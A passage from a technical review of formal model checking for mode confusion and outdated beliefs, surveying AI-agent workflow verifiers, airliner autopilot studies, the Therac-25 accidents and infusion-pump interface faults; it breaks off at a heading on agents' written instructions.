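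As a result, Agentproof can pass a workflow in which an agent acts on an outdated belief. Suppose an agent reads the database setting, waits for a person's approval and then runs the script. The workflow satisfies a rule that a person must approve every destructive action, but the wait gives colleagues more time to switch the setting. An analyst could add a rule that the agent must reread the setting after approval, before running the script. That would shorten the time between reading and running, but a colleague could still switch the setting in between. The search could not detect this because the graph has no event for a colleague's switch.

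Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4Agent*, use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Their library has three layers:

- The structural layer checks the graph, for instance whether a step reads a variable that no earlier step has written.
- The semantic layer gives each step conditions that must hold before it and conditions it should establish. It then checks that earlier steps establish everything a later step needs.
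- The trajectory layer examines a completed run to find the step that failed to do what it should.

The semantic layer assumes that a model can carry out each step under the right conditions. It also tracks which parts of the earlier conversation each step can see. In one workflow, a step meant to verify a software fix needed evidence from an earlier step, but the harness would have run it without the conversation history. The check caught this before the workflow ran.

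This comes closer to representing what an agent knows, but it covers missing information, not outdated information. If one step establishes that the setting is dev, a later step can rely on that condition. The graph describes only what the agent's own steps do, so it doesn't include a colleague switching the setting. The trajectory layer might detect the damage afterwards.

The checks pick out better workflows. On 50 hard software problems, agents solved 58% with workflows that passed the semantic layer and 43% with workflows that failed it, averaged over five models. Each group contained only three workflows, so some of the difference may come from the particular workflows chosen.

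*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in AI agents. It finds that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may need hundreds. Checking an agent before it runs also requires a fixed, finite graph, but most deployed agents choose their next action in response to what they have just seen.

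Dantas and colleagues classify the studies by their place in the process, when the check happens and the formal method used. None of these categories covers whether a model separates the agent's belief from the system's state. One checker they describe, AgentVerify, treats the language model as a source of unpredictable choices within a state machine. If such a state machine included the database setting, a search would find every way the agent could empty the production database. The search could not distinguish an agent misled by an old reading from one that never checked, although the two need different remedies.

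A checker can also pass an unsafe plan if the formal model it receives is wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. The translations were grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer language model, did much better at the narrower job of writing the conditions for Lean4Agent's workflows. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 of these conditions by hand and found mistakes in 36. Nearly all the mistakes made a condition too weak, which can hide a fault, but correcting them did not change any workflow's result.

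Agentproof and Lean4Agent therefore do not represent an agent's belief separately from the state of the system it acts on, and the survey has no category for tools that do. An analyst could still model the two separately in a general-purpose checker. Xavier and colleagues needed about 60 lines to describe an eight-node email workflow for Spin. A twelve-node workflow with five two-valued facts and a definite belief about each has at most 12,288 states, far fewer than the launcher workstation has. Searching a workflow of that size would be easy. The analyst would spend most of the effort deciding which five facts matter, what can change them without the agent seeing it, and what the agent will believe after each step.

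## What has the analysis found in cockpits?

In cockpits, model checking has mostly found problems that crews had already encountered. Rushby, Degani, Heymann and their colleagues analysed the autopilots of the MD-88, Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 airliners, and in each case a crew had encountered the problem before anyone modelled it. Rockwell Collins, a maker of aircraft electronics, worked with NASA on a flight guidance system that existed only as a specification. With no incident to guide them, the engineers found features that might mislead a pilot, but no errors that a pilot had made.

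All three airliner problems concern climbing, descending or levelling off, when pilots most often lose track of the automation. *Detecting Mode Confusion Through Formal Modeling and Analysis* (Miller and Potts, 1999) cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 184 incidents, in which 74% of the errors involved vertical navigation.

### The altitude that the 737 does not display

In 1989, an airline crew was climbing to 27,000 feet. As the aircraft left 26,500 feet, air traffic control cleared them to descend to 24,000. The first officer set the new altitude, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. No altitude warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude, which by then was 28,500 feet. Degani and Heymann's *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction* takes this account from an incident report in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

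As on the MD-88, the autopilot switches to a capture mode by itself when the aircraft nears its target altitude, so that the aircraft levels off smoothly. The 737's autopilot also stores the altitude at which it switched. If the pilot sets a new target during the capture, the autopilot compares it with the stored altitude, not the aircraft's current altitude. In a climb, it will fly to any new target above the stored altitude, even if the aircraft must descend to reach it. If the new target is below the stored altitude, the autopilot drops the limit and the aircraft climbs indefinitely.

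According to Degani and Heymann, pilots do not learn this rule from the manual, in ground school or during their first flights on this type of aircraft. Teaching it would not be enough, because pilots also need to know the stored altitude, which the display never shows. They cannot predict this altitude because it depends on the aircraft's climb rate, altitude and acceleration. To know it, a pilot would have to notice the automatic switch as it happened and read the altimeter at that moment.

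Rushby turned the published descriptions of this autopilot into a Murphi model. The model has eleven altitude levels because the autopilot's behaviour depends on which of several altitudes is higher; the MD-88 model needed no altitudes. One variable records whether the climb or descent has a limit, and another records whether the pilot believes it has one. The invariant requires the two variables to agree whenever the autopilot is on. Murphi explored a few hundred states and found a violation in a fraction of a second.

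Rushby tried two mental models. In the first, the "folk model", pilots remember the common cases. The aircraft usually captures the altitude the pilot sets, so the pilot expects that it always will. The second comes from the training manual, which indicates that setting a new altitude during a capture returns the autopilot to vertical speed mode. Under the usual rule for that mode, the climb or descent has a limit only if the target altitude lies ahead of the aircraft.

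Suppose the aircraft entered capture mode at 25,000 feet and is now climbing through 26,000. The two models then predict different things:

| New altitude | What the aircraft does | Folk model | Manual's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,500 feet | Climbs and levels off there | Right | Right |
| 26,500 feet | Climbs and levels off there | Right | Right |
| 25,500 feet | Descends and levels off there | Right | Wrong, expects a climb without limit |
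| 24,500 feet | Climbs without limit | Wrong, expects a descent and level-off | Right |

The folk model's error is the more dangerous one, and it matches the 1989 incident. A pilot who follows the manual and sets 25,500 feet is surprised only because the aircraft goes to that altitude. Degani and colleagues had found the return to vertical speed mode consistent with the manual, but the mismatch appears when the analyst also checks whether the aircraft will level off afterwards.

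No compromise between the two models would be right every time. For example, two aircraft could be climbing through 26,000 feet in capture mode, one having entered it at 25,000 feet and the other at 25,500. If both pilots set 25,250 feet, the first aircraft descends and levels off while the second climbs without limit, even though both pilots saw the same display when they turned the dial. In Heymann and Degani's terms, two histories that look alike lead to different specification classes, so the fault lies in the machine or its display, and training cannot remove it.

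This cockpit finding bears most directly on outdated beliefs. The crew believed that the aircraft would level off at the altitude in the window, which was true until the first officer turned the dial and the autopilot dropped the limit. They had no indicator to correct the belief and could find out only by watching what the aircraft did next, which was easy to miss at 300 feet per minute.

The crew called the behaviour a design flaw and proposed that an autopilot should not climb past the last assigned altitude once the pilot has selected a lower one. Rushby agrees that the design is flawed, but thinks this repair would only prevent the altitude error and would not give pilots a simple, accurate mental model. He suggests a light beside the altitude window that is on whenever the aircraft will level off. The alternative is a redesign in which turning the dial during a capture puts the autopilot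 in Change Level mode, which always flies to the altitude in the window. Degani and Heymann consider showing the stored altitude, but point out that the pilot would still have to work out what the aircraft will do. Neither paper reports that the manufacturer adopted a repair.

The machine model is better supported here than in the MD-88 study, because an aerospace firm gave Degani and Heymann extensive simulator time to build and validate their models. The counterexample is weaker evidence than its close match with the incident suggests. Murphi first returned a much shorter one, and Rushby switched off two rules and narrowed the invariant to get a sequence he could compare with his other scenarios. The search shows that the incident was possible in the model, but not that an analyst who had never read the report would have picked it out.

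### The A320 that climbed during a descent

The A320 has a mode that keeps the aircraft on the descent path the pilot has set, even if its speed rises. When the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed, an older form of speed protection switched the autopilot to an "open" mode, which gives priority to airspeed. The autopilot entered open descent if the altitude set in the window was below the aircraft, and open climb if it was above.

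On an approach, pilots may set the window to the altitude they would climb to if they abandoned the landing, which can be above the aircraft. If they then extend the flaps while flying too fast, the maximum speed drops at once to the lower limit for extended flaps. The aircraft is now over the limit, so the protection selects open climb. The pilots expect to continue down to the runway, but the aircraft starts to climb.

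A similar protection on the older Airbus A310 played a part in an incident on 24 September 1994, when Tarom Flight 381 was approaching Paris Orly. According to Bass, Feigh and colleagues (2011) in *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems*, after the aircraft climbed unexpectedly, the pilots disconnected the autopilot but left the automatic throttle engaged, and it kept commanding high thrust. They also set the trim fully nose-up, apparently by accident, and held the nose down with the controls. When they relaxed their grip, the aircraft pitched up violently and stalled.

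Crow, Javaux and Rushby (2000), in *Models and Mechanized Methods that Integrate Human Factors into Automation Design*, reproduced the problem with six variables and about ten Murphi rules, based on a description of the A320's modes. They first checked only the requirement that a descending aircraft never switch to open climb, without a mental model, and Murphi found the violation. Murphi found no problem with a second design, which stays in the original mode and reduces the rate of descent to keep the speed down. Airbus had already made this change after several incidents in airline service, and Crow and colleagues call their example "an after-the-fact reconstruction".

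In a further run, the researchers added a mental model that left out the switch from descent to open climb, because pilots tend to forget transitions they rarely or never meet, and most will never see this one. Murphi found a mismatch, as it was bound to once they had removed a transition they knew the machine could make. The search also proved that this transition could occur during a normal approach.

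The pilots' belief was outdated, because the autopilot was following the descent path until the speed protection took over. The pilots triggered the change themselves by extending the flaps, which has no obvious connection with the autopilot's mode. To anticipate the change, they would have had to recall a rule they had probably never seen in operation, realise that extending the flaps would put the aircraft over its speed limit, and remember that the altitude in the window was above them.

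### Adding the aircraft to the model

Bass and colleagues, including Rushby, who had taken part in the earlier studies, object that the models in those studies do not include the aircraft. The models compare the pilot's belief with the autopilot's internal state, but a pilot is surprised by the aircraft's behaviour, seen on the instruments or felt.

Bass and colleagues modeled flight with rough relations, such as "if the nose is up, the aircraft gains altitude", because exact equations would make an exhaustive search require a great deal of computation. They ran SAL, the solver-based checker, on a model of the speed protection with real-valued altitude and airspeed. The checker searched for a sequence of up to twenty steps in which the pilots intend to descend but the aircraft gains more than 90 feet in one step.

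The first counterexample took five steps and was physically absurd. The airspeed jumped from 200 to 401 in one step, just over the model's limit of 400, and later fell to zero. Nothing in the rough relations ruled this out. Bass and colleagues then limited changes in airspeed to 10 per step and tied altitude more closely to the angle of the nose. The second counterexample followed the known problem:

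| Event | Autopilot mode | Altitude | Pilots' intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The window shows 3,291 feet, and the pilots select a descent | Descent path | 2,989 | Descend |
| The pilots extend the flaps, which lowers the speed limit to 180 | Descent path | 2,988 | Descend |
| The speed protection takes over | Open climb | 2,989 | Descend |
| The aircraft begins to respond | Open climb | 2,990 | Descend |
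| The aircraft climbs strongly | Open climb | 3,291 | Descend |

The alarm goes off in the last row, but a check for error states would flag the outdated belief two steps earlier, when the pilots could still prevent the climb.

The pilots in this model receive the airspeed and altitude, but no rule uses either value to change their intention. They would still intend to descend however high the aircraft climbed. The model can therefore show that the aircraft will behave differently from what the pilots expect, but not how soon they will notice.

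Some of the numbers are still implausible, such as a nose angle of a few hundredths of a degree during a strong climb, and Bass and colleagues chose several of the constants somewhat arbitrarily. They planned to reproduce scenarios like this in a detailed simulator. They also distinguish adding a constraint to make a model more accurate from adding one to push the counterexample in a preferred direction. That distinction matters when the researchers already know which incident they want to see. An analyst working on a new design would have to decide whether an odd counterexample was a modelling error or a real hazard without a known incident to guide them.

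### What simulation found that the search did not

Two later papers apply model checking and simulation to the Tarom incident. The simulation uses software in place of the pilots and follows the aircraft over time. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013) conclude that the case shows why model checking alone has difficulty with such systems. In *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Human Performance Simulation*, Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2014) report that both methods identified the surprise from the Tarom flight, and that the simulation also identified others caused by the same speed protection.

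An exhaustive search can miss such surprises because it covers only the model and property the analyst wrote down. Bolton and colleagues note that formal verification scales less well than simulation, so simulations can include more detail, such as delays and forces.

Gelman and colleagues do not report that model checking found any surprise that the simulation missed. In their comparison, it confirmed the known problem using a second method. This is weak evidence of how often either method finds such problems, since both started from an incident that had already happened.

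### A flight guidance system with no incident behind it

The Rockwell Collins work began with a specification of a flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's position, speed and attitude with what the crew has asked for and tells the autopilot how to reduce the difference. In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues used a simplified composite of several real systems for business jets, so the specification did not describe any aircraft in service.

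They connected an executable version of the model to a mock-up of a flight deck, so that pilots, designers and human factors experts could press its buttons and watch the modes change on an extra display. They also translated the model by hand into the language of the theorem prover PVS, stated properties they expected to be false, and used the failed proofs as a list of exceptions.

The first property was that the mode never changes without crew input. One failed proof showed that if the aircraft goes too fast while the flight director (which shows the pilots which way to steer) is off, the system turns it on and activates two default modes. The researchers were not surprised, and already had a different vertical mode in mind for the finished model. Turning the flight director on also puts guidance cues on the display, so a pilot has a chance to notice the change.

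The second property was that the system never ignores the crew, where an input counts as ignored if it leaves the mode unchanged. The proof failed for controls including the wheel that sets vertical speed or pitch, because turning it does not always change the mode. However, this definition would also count a turn that correctly sets a new vertical speed within the current mode, so somebody still has to decide which of the listed cases would confuse a pilot.

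Miller and Potts describe three possible sources of mode confusion in the same system: this wheel, which changes the mode only in some situations; similar labels on the display; and the response to the flight director's switch. The switch may confuse pilots because it doesn't always turn the flight director off. According to one of the properties that Butler and colleagues wrote down, it can do so only if the autopilot is disengaged and the aircraft is not flying too fast.

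Miller and Potts also distinguish between a pilot being wrong about the system's rules and being wrong about its current state, but their formal model does not include the pilot's beliefs, so it cannot show which of these mistakes a feature will cause. *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods* (Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl, 2003) continued this work in a collaboration between Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota.

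Checking only how an autopilot moves between modes can also miss serious problems. Butler and colleagues give the example of an Airbus A330 that crashed at Toulouse in 1994 during a test flight with a simulated engine failure. The autopilot unexpectedly entered an altitude mode that lacked the protection against extreme pitch that all the other modes had. To detect that inconsistency, an analyst would also have to model how the autopilot controls the aircraft in each mode.

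### How much was new?

Model checking has reproduced three airliner problems that were already known. Four of the papers concern the speed protection alone, so there are fewer independent tests than studies. The clearest new findings are two faults in proposed repairs to the MD-88.

| Finding | Was the problem known before? | What changed without the pilot's command or knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| MD-88: no level-off | Yes, from a simulator study | The autopilot disarmed the capture, and a small window went blank |
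| MD-88: faults in two proposed repairs | No, but the repairs existed only on paper | In the first repair, altitude hold cancelled the capture |
| 737: climb away from the assigned altitude | Yes, from a pilot's report | The autopilot dropped the limit, and no display showed it |
| A320: climb during an approach | Yes, from several incidents | The autopilot switched from descent to climb |
| Flight guidance system: flight director turns on | The researchers intended it | The mode changed, but guidance cues appeared |
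| Flight guidance system: wheel sometimes leaves the mode unchanged | No incident, since nobody had flown the system | Nothing |

Each of the three known airliner problems involves a belief that was true until the machine changed, so the method can represent the kind of error that an outdated belief causes. These successes do not establish how often the method raises false alarms, because the researchers chose the part of each autopilot where they knew something had gone wrong. A fair test would apply the method to a whole autopilot without consulting its incident record, then count how many counterexamples matched later incidents and how many never caused a problem.

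None of the airliner analyses led to a reported design change. Airbus changed its speed protection because of incidents, and model checking later supported the decision. Model checking has influenced other avionics designs during development. Cofer, Whalen and Miller describe a project in which product engineers came to check properties after every design change. The project found and corrected 98 software design errors in early models, though the paper gives no count of mode confusions. Still, this suggests that engineers will use such tools when they get the results early enough to act on them.

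### Have pilots confirmed the predictions?

The studies of the 737 and A320 compare their counterexamples with past incidents. These incidents are evidence about real pilots, but they don't reveal how many other crews met the same situation and noticed in time. In other research, a captain flew the simulator for Degani and Heymann, which helped them understand the machine. Butler and colleagues built their mock-up so that pilots could review it, while Gelman and colleagues used software in place of pilots.

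In the largest consultation with pilots, reported by Crow and colleagues, Denis Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, gave seven Airbus instructors and test pilots a questionnaire on 268 possible mode transitions on the A340. For each condition that a transition depends on, they rated from 1 to 4 how important it was for safety that a pilot know about it. Javaux could then build a minimal mental model by keeping only the conditions that scored above 2.5. For engaging both autopilots at once, the model kept the limits on airspeed and dropped those on pitch and bank.

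The experts agreed on some transitions and differed widely on others. They rated the transitions by recalling incidents and difficult cases, a method that missed the switch to open climb that had surprised A320 crews. Crow and colleagues proposed running the resulting mental models through Murphi to see whether a pilot who knew only the conditions the experts rated highly would be safe. This would check the experts' advice against the machine's behavior without testing the predictions on pilots.

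The most recent of these cockpit studies dates from 2014, and the 737 case would still make a good experiment. Line pilots could fly a simulator at 26,000 feet, with a capture that began at 25,000, and set each of the four altitudes in Rushby's comparison. Each time, they would predict what the aircraft would do before it responded. Pilots who use the folk model should be wrong at 24,500 feet and right at 25,500, while those who follow the manual should show the reverse pattern. If the errors fell evenly across all four settings, neither mental model would describe the pilots, and the analyst would need a better one before trusting a search that found no mismatch.

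## What has it found in medical devices?

Formal analysis has found faults in commercial drug pumps, and researchers have reproduced several of them on the real devices. Most of these faults concern how a pump handles numbers and key presses. Few of the studies consider what a nurse remembers about a pump. The clearest medical case of outdated information comes from an accident investigation, and it involved the machine's own software relying on an old reading.

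### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. According to *Medical Devices*, an appendix on the machine, a turntable rotated the equipment for each mode into the path of the beam. X-ray treatment started with a much stronger beam than electron treatment, and the X-ray equipment had to weaken it.

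On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays instead of the prescribed "e" for electrons. The operator moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the other fields. The console showed "verified" and then "beam ready". When the operator started the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a delivered dose of 6 units out of 202. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as usual after a pause, and the beam struck the patient again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, against a prescribed 180. The patient died five months later. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who also died.

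Leveson and Turner trace the fault to two programs that read the treatment mode separately. One positioned the turntable. The other chose the beam settings and then spent about eight seconds setting the magnets that steer the beam. It should have watched for edits during that time, but a programming error made it stop watching after the first of several short delays. An operator who finished a correction quickly enough left the machine in two modes at once:

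| Event | Screen | Turntable | Beam settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator enters "x", and the software starts setting the magnets | X-ray | X-ray | X-ray |
| The operator changes "x" to "e" within the eight seconds | Electron | Electron | X-ray |

The beam program was using a value that was correct when the program read it but had since changed, which is the "read, switch, wipe" sequence inside a single machine. The operator's belief that the whole machine was in electron mode was also wrong, but it was not outdated, because it had never been true. Looking at the screen again would not have corrected it, because the screen showed the mode the operator had typed, whatever the beam settings were. The word "verified" did not refer to the beam settings either. *The Operator Interface* explains that the system was comparing the values the operator had set by hand in the treatment room with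 those typed at the console.

Leveson and Turner found no sign of a check that the turntable and the beam settings agreed. An analyst could write that check as an invariant, and a model checker would find a violation in a few steps if the model allowed an edit during the eight seconds. But the model would need a separate mode variable for each program. If the analyst used one variable for "the mode", as the screen did, the model checker would find no violation.

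Ordinary testing missed the fault. Engineers from the manufacturer, AECL, tested the machine for a day after the first accident without reproducing Malfunction 54. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and found that the malfunction depended on fast editing, which took practice. An older model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but separate protective circuits stopped the beam, so the only result was blown fuses. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students arrived, because students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. An exhaustive search also tries sequences that a trained user would not. However, Leveson and Turner warn against concentrating on single bugs, and blame the accidents more on poor software engineering and a design that relied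 on software for safety.

### Can a nurse predict what a key will do?

Infusion pumps deliver drugs to a patient at a programmed rate. *Verification of User Interface Software* (Harrison, Masci and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate of 56,000 adverse event reports about these pumps in the United States between 2005 and 2009, including at least 500 deaths. Mistakes in using the pumps were a significant factor.

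Masci, Rukšėnas and colleagues (2013), in *The benefits of formalising design guidelines*, analysed how users enter numbers on two commercial pumps, the Alaris GP and the B. Braun Infusomat Space. They tested for predictability, which they define in terms of key presses. Let p and q be any two sequences of key presses, let r be any further sequence, and let I(p) be what the pump shows after p. The pump is predictable if:

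`I(p) = I(q)` implies `I(pr) = I(qr)`

If two histories lead to the same display, the same keys must have the same effect from then on. This condition resembles Heymann and Degani's condition on histories that look alike, except that here the operator cannot use anything seen earlier.

Masci and colleagues checked the condition by running a second model alongside the model of each pump. The second model represents an expert who knows every rule of the pump but remembers nothing and relies entirely on the current display. Both pumps failed the check.

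The B. Braun pump has up and down keys that change the number, and left and right keys that choose which digit to change. It also has a hidden memory. If a key press would take the number past its limit, the pump shows the limit and may store another number, which a later press can bring back. The first row below is the counterexample, and the second follows from the rules that the researchers give for the pump:

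| Keys pressed, starting from 0 | Display | Selected digit | Hidden memory | Result of pressing up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, left, down | 0.1 | Tens | 10 | 10 |
| Right, up, left, left | 0.1 | Tens | Empty | 10.1 |

The Alaris pump has a key for large increases, and the value rises faster if the user holds the key down. When the display shows 10, the next step can be to 11 or 20, depending on how long the user has held the key.

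The model checker also confirmed a workaround for each pump. B. Braun users can empty the memory by moving the cursor, and Alaris users can press the fast keys repeatedly instead of holding them. Later Alaris software underlines the digits that the keys will change. Masci and colleagues worked out the pumps' rules by reading the manuals and trying the devices. This could have introduced errors, but the problems they found also occur on the real pumps. They could include the full range of numbers because they modelled only number entry.

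### Which mode is the pump in?

*Reusing Models and Properties in the Analysis of Similar Interactive Devices* (Harrison, Campos and Masci, 2013) used IVY to compare the modes of the same two pumps.

| Question | Alaris GP | B. Braun Infusomat Space |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mode display show whether the pump is infusing? | Not always. Several messages on the top line can appear both while it is infusing and while it is on hold | Yes |
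| Does it show which value the user is entering? | Not always. One top line covers both volume and time, and only the position of an arrow tells them apart | Yes |
| Do the function keys keep their meaning? | Not always. The third key usually means "quit", but sometimes "back" or "ok" | Mostly. The keys have fixed labels, and the display often explains their current use |

The Alaris is more ambiguous partly because it lets the nurse do more while the drug is flowing. Harrison and colleagues do not conclude that it is the worse pump, because a nurse might also hear the motor or notice other parts of the display. They say clinicians and human factors specialists have to judge whether each ambiguity matters.

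The researchers had to limit the range of numbers so the search could finish. In the B. Braun model, each digit could only be 0 or 1. Even so, checking the Alaris properties took about four hours on a laptop.

This simplification hid a fault. In the reduced Alaris model, pressing the slow down key always undid a press of the slow up key, except at the ends of the range. That model allowed only whole numbers from 0 to 7, according to the 2017 study by Harrison and colleagues. When the researchers restored the real numbers and used the theorem prover PVS, they found that the same property failed at 99.9. Pressing up gives 100, but pressing down then gives 99, because the pump moves in tenths below 100 and in whole units from 100 upwards. A nurse who tried to undo one accidental press could therefore leave the rate slightly wrong. Later software for the pump fixed this.

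### The FDA's requirements for pumps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve most new pumps before they go on sale. Masci, Curzon and colleagues (2013) report in *Verification of interactive software for medical devices* that more than five thousand devices a year go through the FDA's usual clearance route, each with a file that typically runs to tens of thousands of pages. Reviewers have 90 days and work from the documents, without examining the device.

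In its Generic Infusion Pump project, the FDA worked with researchers on model-based checks that might make this review more rigorous. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Safety Research*, the project offers a sample hazard analysis and reference safety specifications for a patient-controlled pump, which lets patients give themselves extra pain relief by pressing a button. The FDA invites researchers and developers to refine the analysis and specifications.

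Masci and colleagues found that almost half of the 97 draft requirements for these pumps concerned the user interface. They translated five into logic and worked through a proof of one on a commercial patient-controlled pump. That requirement reads, "Clearing of the pump settings and resetting of the pump shall require confirmation." The "and" could mean that confirmation is needed for either action or only for both together. The researchers asked the FDA, which said that either action alone required it. The proof failed at first because the model included impossible states, such as a pump infusing while switched off, and succeeded once the researchers ruled these out.

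Harrison and colleagues then applied the same five requirements, and four based on general principles of interface design, to the Alaris GP. The results that bear most on mode confusion were mixed:

| Requirement | Result |
|---|---|
| The pump sounds an alert if someone leaves it paused too long | Proved |
| Changing a setting takes at least two steps | Proved for volume and time, but fails for the infusion rate unless the nurse has locked it |
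| A change of data entry mode changes the top line | Fails in two cases, which the researchers excluded because the rest of the display looks different |
| The same key confirms every number | Fails when the nurse enters a volume and a time together |

Two of these results matter when a nurse leaves the bedside. If the nurse wrongly remembers starting the infusion, the alert corrects that belief. But if the nurse has not locked the rate, someone else can change it with one accidental key press, and the pause alert does not cover that change.

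FDA staff also took part in the research. Two of them were authors of Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS*, which examined the source code of a real pump. The paper does not name the pump, which was no longer on sale in the United States. The analysis found several ways in which the pump mishandled what a user typed:

| Number typed | What the pump does |
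|---|---|
| 100.1 | Registers 1001 without a warning |
| 200.1 | Rejects it as "HIGH", although the limit is 1,200 |
| 9.9.1 | Registers 9.91 |
| 10.09 | Registers 10 |

The pump ignored a decimal point typed after a number of 100 or more, so a correct entry of 100.1 set a rate about ten times too high. Masci and colleagues confirmed these faults in the pump's actual software and saw similar behaviour when they typed the same numbers into another manufacturer's pump. The nurse would be mistaken about how the pump handles decimal points, and the belief that it had accepted 100.1 would be false from the start.

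The researchers analysed about 2,000 lines of code, while the FDA says a modern pump may have more than 100,000. Collaboration with the regulator did not make the method part of normal product approval. In 2017, Harrison and colleagues wrote that developers did not routinely use these tools. They considered it unrealistic to expect regulators to build models of finished products, and wanted manufacturers to supply the models with their applications. The manufacturer of the Alaris pump fixed faults of the kind the researchers had found, though the research may not have been the reason.

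### Adding the operator's task and mistakes

The pump studies above mostly let the user press any available key at any time. Matthew Bolton and Ellen Bass added a model of what the user is trying to do. They studied the Baxter iPump, with tasks such as switching it on, entering a volume and stopping the infusion. According to Harrison and colleagues, Bolton and Bass also examined correct tasks systematically to find sequences in which a user might go wrong. The full pump model was too large for their model checker, so they used a simplified model.

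*A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) explains the method, EOFM, using a car's cruise control. Each activity in the task can have conditions for starting, repeating and finishing. A mental action, such as noting a reading, sets a variable that later steps can use. That variable could hold a nurse's memory of the infusion rate, and the memory could become outdated if the rate changed.

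A search that includes only correct behaviour can show that a system is safe for operators who follow the task as written, but it can miss accidents that begin with an error. On the Therac-25, the correct task for an electron treatment is to type "e" and continue. A search limited to this task would never reach the accident, in which the operator typed "x" by mistake and went back to correct it. To find it, the analyst would have to add both the wrong key and its correction.

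### How this compares with aviation

The pump studies provide better evidence than the cockpit studies that formal analysis can find unknown faults. The pump researchers started from general principles, such as predictability and consistency, rather than from known incidents, and they found specific faults in commercial products. Anyone with the pump could then check these faults by pressing the same keys, whereas checking an autopilot takes a simulator or an aircraft.

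There is less evidence that these faults confuse the people who use the pumps. Masci and colleagues cite an experiment by Patrick Oladimeji and others in which people using the Alaris interface often overshot or undershot the number they wanted. The changing step size may explain this, but the studies do not show how often nurses encounter the counterexamples or whether they notice them in time.

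### A nurse who returns to a changed pump

Nurses are often interrupted, which Masci and colleagues give as a reason to test whether a pump is predictable. A nurse who returns to a predictable pump can tell from the display what each key will do, without remembering what happened before. The check doesn't cover nurses who act on what they remember instead of looking at the display.

Suppose a nurse sets an Alaris pump to 120 millilitres an hour and leaves. A colleague raises the rate to 220. The nurse comes back intending to raise it from 120 to 130, and presses the fast up key once without reading the display:

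| Event | Pump's rate | Rate predicted by the expert without a memory | Rate the nurse believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse sets the rate | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| A colleague changes it | 220 | 220 | 120 |
| The nurse presses fast up once | 230 | 230 | 130 |

The pump passes the predictability check at every step because the modelled expert starts from the current display each time. Rushby's pilot who checks the light before every action has the same advantage. The pump would also pass checks on visibility and consistency, because it shows its rate clearly and the key works as it should. A check for error states would flag the second row, before the nurse touched the pump.

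In their comparison of the two pumps, Harrison, Campos and Masci came closer to modelling what the clinician remembers. They added a layer that records the clinician's progress, such as whether they have confirmed the volume. But the modelled clinician can confirm the volume only when the pump's actual value matches the prescription, so the model excludes misreadings. The layer also lets the clinician change a number with the Alaris fast up key only while they are entering that number and it is still below the prescribed value. This leaves out a colleague who changes the rate for some other reason.

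To cover the returning nurse, an analyst would have to record who pressed each key and what the nurse last read. Storing the remembered rate, volume and time, each with eight possible values, would multiply the maximum size of the reduced Alaris model by 512. Storing only a yes-or-no flag for each setting would multiply it by eight. The flag turns off when somebody else changes the setting and turns on again when the nurse reads it. The model checker could search for any sequence in which the nurse adjusts a setting while its flag is off.

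## Where would an AI agent's mental model come from?

Before a model checker can use an operator's mental model, someone has to write it as a state machine. Researchers have derived the mental models of pilots and wheelchair users from manuals, interviews, observation and simplified copies of the machine model, with reservations about each source. An AI agent offers some sources that a person doesn't, including a complete log of its actions and the exact text of its instructions.

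### How researchers obtained models of people

| Source | Main doubt |
|---|---|
| Training material | It describes a generic operator, while real operators learn and forget |
| Interviews | People may believe one thing and act on another |
| Observation | Researchers dispute how reliably behaviour reveals a mental model |
| A simplified machine model | The analyst chooses which rules the operator has lost |

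Bredereke and Lankenau describe a difficulty that affects all four. During a task, a person uses a working version of their long-term knowledge of the machine, which keeps only the parts they think are relevant.

In their wheelchair study, they avoided most of this by interviewing Lankenau, who had driven the wheelchair extensively and could write the mental model directly in CSP. Lankenau had also seen the source code, so they wrote down the mental model before going back to the code to describe the machine. They concede that an expert's model can't reveal a novice's mistakes.

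Even so, the search found a false rule in the expert's mental model. Lankenau assumed that the steering returned to straight whenever the chair stood still, but the chair can turn its wheels while stationary. A user who doesn't know this may start moving before steering and then be unable to turn sharply enough to get past an obstacle. After the researchers corrected the mental model, a second search of about 100,000 states found no further confusion. That result holds only for Lankenau, and only while the corrected mental model stays the same.

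Rushby calls this kind of error inferential simplification, in which a person extends a familiar rule to cases it doesn't fit. People also forget rules they seldom need, such as the A320's switch from descent to climb. An analyst can therefore build a mental model by simplifying the machine model in these two ways. The result is plausible but depends on the analyst's choices, and both kinds of simplification come from research on human memory. A harness can send an agent the full instructions with every request, so an analyst has little reason to assume that the agent forgets rare rules as a pilot does.

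In their 2023 survey, Wang and Pinto still described extracting an accurate mental model from a human operator as a challenge.

### The agent's written instructions

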